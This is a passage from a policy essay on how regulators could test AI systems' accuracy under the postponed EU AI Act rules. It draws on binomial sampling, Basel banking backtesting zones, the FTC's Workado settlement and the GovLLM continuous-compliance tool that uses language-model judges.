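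An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed much of this. Articles 12 and 15 were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses that the act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the same dates as the act's human oversight rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The act will generally apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A welfare agency that buys a fraud detector in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before these rules apply.

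The amendment did not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, which falls under the act's general start date of 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists monitoring as a current duty for AI in some regulated products. But the amendment postponed both the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. Until those apply, it is unclear what a provider would measure its system against.

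Providers also have little guidance on how to monitor. The old wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 72* gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The amendment replaced this requirement with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The law firm Steptoe notes that providers must still have a plan.

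Technical standards could fill some of the gaps. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on logging and accuracy, among other subjects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay in preparing standards as one reason for the amendment.

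One harmonised standard, on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, Digital Policy Alert reports. It mainly helps providers show that they have the right procedures. The draft European standard on logging went out for comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. An international standard on the same subject was further along, but *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither was final. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists no published standard on accuracy. Even when that standard is published, it may specify how providers should measure accuracy but not how accurate a system must be.

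The act is more specific about what regulators can do. The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order access to a system, require a company to keep data and appoint outside auditors. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it defies an order. National authorities oversee most other systems, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported after the amendment that several countries had not yet appointed theirs. These powers will help a regulator get performance data, but the regulator will still need a way to judge it.

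### What 1,000 decisions can prove

Suppose a standard allows a benefits agency's software to get up to 2% of its decisions wrong. An auditor draws 1,000 decisions at random and checks them again. If the true error rate is exactly 2%, such samples will contain 20 errors on average, but some will contain more and some fewer. The binomial distribution gives the chance of finding exactly *k* errors:

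P(*k*) = C(1000, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(1000 − *k*)

C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* decisions out of 1,000. Adding up the results for 0 to 12 errors gives 3.8%, which is the chance that a system at the limit would make 12 errors or fewer. A worse system would do this well even less often. Since 3.8% is below 5%, an auditor who finds 12 errors or fewer can be 95% confident that the software complies. Thirteen errors are too many, because a system at the limit would make 13 or fewer 6.4% of the time.

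The same calculation shows that it takes 29 errors to prove a breach to the 95% standard of proof. A system at the limit has a 3.3% chance of making 29 or more errors. Its chance of making 28 or more is 5.07%, just above the 5% that the standard allows.

| Errors in 1,000 decisions | What the sample proves | If the agency must prove compliance | If the regulator must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
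| 0–12 | Compliance | Passes | Passes |
| 13–28 | Neither | Fails | Passes |
| 29 or more | A breach | Fails | Fails |

An agency with 20 errors could thus pass in one country and fail in another with the same 2% limit and the same evidence, only because the two legislatures placed the burden of proof on different parties.

Either choice leads to some wrong decisions. If the agency must prove compliance, software with a true error rate of 1%, half the permitted rate, will still fail about 21% of the time. If the regulator must prove a breach, it will miss software with a true error rate of 3% about 40% of the time. The agency should probably bear the burden when it wants permission to start using the software or expand its use, since it controls the data and can pay for a larger sample. For a fine, the regulator should have to prove a breach, because a punishment should rest on more than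 a failure to prove innocence.

A larger sample makes the burden of proof matter less. With 4,000 decisions, the inconclusive range shrinks from 1.3%–2.8% to about 1.6%–2.4%. An agency whose software is well within the limit would then have a good chance of proving it.

The calculation assumes that one error does not make another more likely, which is often untrue of software. If someone enters the wrong income limit for single parents, the software may get every affected claim wrong, and 15 of the 20 errors in a sample could have the same cause. The measured error rate would still be correct for that sample, but the rate could be very different in a month with fewer single parents, so the binomial limits would be too narrow.

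### How bank supervisors use three zones

Bank supervisors have had a rule for such evidence since the 1990s. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb trading losses. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the bank loses more than that, the day counts as an *exception*. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year.

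The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts models into three zones by their number of exceptions. Up to four is green, and the supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine is yellow, and the bank must hold more capital unless it can show its model is sound. Ten or more is red, and the supervisor presumes the model is faulty, raises the capital requirement automatically and investigates.

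The committee used three zones because no single cut-off worked well. Its error probabilities, which come from the same binomial formula, show why:

| Share of days on which losses stay within the model's estimate | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

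If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models. If they rejected only models with ten or more, they would accept 77.9% of models that produce three times as many exceptions as they should. The yellow zone lets a supervisor respond to weak evidence with a mild measure and gives the bank a chance to explain the exceptions before the supervisor takes stronger action. For example, the bank might show that several exceptions came from one sudden market change.

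The current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same zones but calls the middle one amber. The multiplier in the capital calculation is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.92 at nine and 2.00 at ten or more. A supervisor can also stop a bank from using the model. Two other features would be useful for AI. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid an exception by losing that day's records. Each trading desk also has its own test, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must use the supervisor's standard formula instead of the bank's model. The other desks can keep using the model, much as Waymo could keep driving on city streets.

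The rule does not transfer completely to AI, mainly because a bank learns almost immediately whether its model was right, from the profit or loss it already calculates every day. A benefits agency learns whether a refusal was correct only if it pays somebody to review the file.

The capital charge also works unusually well as a penalty, because the extra capital protects the bank from losses its model underestimated. Fining a benefits agency for its software's errors does not help a family left without rent money. The nearest equivalent to the capital charge might be to have staff decide more of the claims themselves. Having someone review each of the software's decisions would be less reliable, since reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct.

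A bank could avoid exceptions by overstating its likely losses every day, but having to hold more capital as a result discourages this. The provider of a fraud detector could similarly avoid false accusations by setting it to flag almost nobody, and would face no similar deterrent. A regulator would therefore need a second metric, such as recall.

### Testing a company's own claims

A regulator without its own threshold can hold a company to the figure the company advertises. Workado claimed that the software it sold was 98% accurate at detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, independent testing found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC announced a settlement with Workado in April 2025.

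The complaint alleged that the model behind the tool could reliably classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). As with Epic's first sepsis model, a buyer who saw only the headline figure could not tell that it did not apply to their intended use.

The FTC's consumer protection director said Workado's tool "did no better than a coin toss", which may be too harsh. The analysis of the order describes the 53% as the share of non-academic, AI-generated text that the tool classified correctly. This is the tool's recall, which doesn't measure how often it mislabeled human writing as AI-generated. If the tool was right about 98% of human texts, its accuracy on an equal mix of human and AI-generated texts would be about 76%, much better than a coin toss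 but still far below the 98% that Workado advertised.

A regulator needs few test cases to disprove a claim of 98% accuracy. A tool that accurate would make about two mistakes in 100 texts, and the chance of its making 47 is practically zero. The FTC also alleged that Workado lacked reliable evidence for its claim when it made it, an argument that did not depend on the tool's true accuracy. The company therefore had to justify its number, and even a regulator with no testing laboratory could have asked to see the evidence.

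The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence, describe it on its website and send the FTC compliance reports. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years. The order does not require Workado to pay anything, but each later violation could cost it up to $53,088. Because Workado settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

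This approach is cheap and fits existing law, but a company can avoid it by advertising no figure. Article 15 of the AI Act should make that harder in Europe, because providers of high-risk systems will have to declare how accurate those systems are. A regulator could then test the declared figure even without agreement on what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers might respond by understating accuracy. A hiring tool that is 95% accurate would easily pass a test against a declared figure of 85%, though buyers may prefer a competitor that declares 90%.

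An honest claim does not make a product acceptable. If Workado had advertised 53% accuracy, the FTC would have had no reason to object to the figure, but a teacher who used the tool could still have accused innocent students. Testing a company's claims mainly protects people who rely on them to choose a product, but a minimum standard can protect others, such as these students.

### Compliance as a live signal

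A system can pass a yearly or quarterly test and get worse the following week. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, calls the belief that a system stays compliant after passing a "compliance fiction". Dussert proposes that organisations calculate compliance continuously from a system's behaviour in use, and has built free software, GovLLM, to do this for language models.

GovLLM works roughly as follows:

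1. An organisation chooses criteria for each use of a model, such as transparency and data privacy, and gives each one a weight and a minimum score.
2. Other language models act as judges and score the model's answers from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The weighted average is the overall score.
3. If the model falls below the minimum on any criterion, the software stops sending it requests for that use, however high its overall score.
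4. If the judges disagree strongly, the software refers the answer to a person.

A new model also needs human approval before it goes into use, and the software automatically suspends a model whose score drops too far. Separate minimums are sensible because excellent transparency should not make up for leaking personal data.

The judges are the weak point. Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 cases, using yes-or-no questions about whether each answer broke a rule. They agreed with the prepared answers 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by as much as 25 percentage points. Some judges correctly described a violation in their explanation but then marked the answer as compliant. Dussert used small models so that an organisation could run them on its own computers without sending personal data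 elsewhere. Larger models might do better, but the organisation would have to show that they did.

Even a much better judge would distort the result if violations were rare. Suppose that 2% of answers break a rule, and that a judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad answers. It will flag 90% of the violations and 10% of everything else:

(0.02 × 0.9) + (0.98 × 0.1) = 11.6%

The dashboard would show almost six times the true violation rate. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the dashboard would rise only to 13.2%, and a manager might dismiss the change as noise. Someone who knew the judge's error rates could correct the figure, but people would have to check a random sample of answers to find those rates.

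Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A system with a true error rate of 2% has a 3.3% chance of making 29 or more errors in a sample of 1,000. If a regulator took a new sample every month, the chance of at least one such result in a year would be about 33%. A company could exploit this random variation by testing repeatedly and publishing only its best month. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the testing schedule in advance and counting every result.

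Live metrics are better for deciding when to investigate than for deciding whether an organisation complies. A sudden rise in flagged answers is a good reason to draw a random sample and have people check it, and the regulator can base its decision on that sample. The regulator would also have to set or at least approve the minimum scores, because in GovLLM the organisation that uses the model sets its own.

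Used this way, the proposal fits well with Article 72, which will require providers to evaluate each system's compliance throughout its lifetime. A provider can suspend a model within minutes of a bad signal, before any regulator hears of it. That could prevent harm even if many alarms are false, provided the service can run without the model for a few hours.

### What a policymaker has to decide

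A policymaker who wants a performance record to lead to a decision has to make seven choices. For the benefits software, they might look like this:

| Choice | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of refusals that are wrong, with wrongful approvals measured separately |
| Threshold | No more than 2% of refusals wrong |
| Sample | 1,000 refusals each quarter, which the auditor draws at random from one version of the software |
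| Burden of proof | On the agency when it wants to start or expand using the software, and on the regulator when it wants to impose a fine |
| Access | The auditor sees the logs and full case files, and a missing file counts as an error |
| Trigger | The quarterly sample, plus an extra one if live metrics, complaints or successful appeals rise sharply |
| Consequence | At 13 to 28 errors, the agency explains them and pays for a larger sample. At 29, staff take over refusals until the agency fixes the fault |

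The error threshold is the most political choice. If the agency refuses 500,000 claims a year, allowing 2% of refusals to be wrong permits 10,000 wrong refusals. One way to set the threshold is to measure how often staff wrongly refused claims before the software was introduced, and require the software to do at least as well. But the staff's error rate may also have been unacceptable, and a legislature may reasonably require a lower one.

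The threshold also determines the sample size. By the rule of three, proving compliance with a 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 decisions without an error. Protecting particular groups requires more checks. To prove that the software meets the 2% limit for disabled claimants, the auditor needs to check at least 149 decisions about them, and more if any are wrong. The policymaker can pay for the extra checks, require the software's owner to pay for them, or accept less certainty.

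Whoever makes these choices should publish them before seeing the results, so that neither the company nor the regulator can change the test to suit the outcome. If a law only requires an audit, as Illinois's will from 2028, the company and its auditor may make most of the choices.

The access an auditor needs depends on the metric. An auditor who sees only the software's outputs can count refusals but can't tell which were wrong. Access to the case files solves this, but the files contain medical and financial details, so the law must authorise the auditor to read them and limit any other use of them.

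The regulator has to be able to impose the consequence in practice. If the agency has dismissed the staff who used to decide claims, stopping the software would stop payments to people with valid claims, so the regulator would probably let a faulty system keep running. The agency should therefore have to keep enough trained staff to take over, and practise doing so, before it gets permission to use the software. This reduces the savings from automation, but it lets the regulator use its strongest power, stopping the software, without cutting off valid payments.
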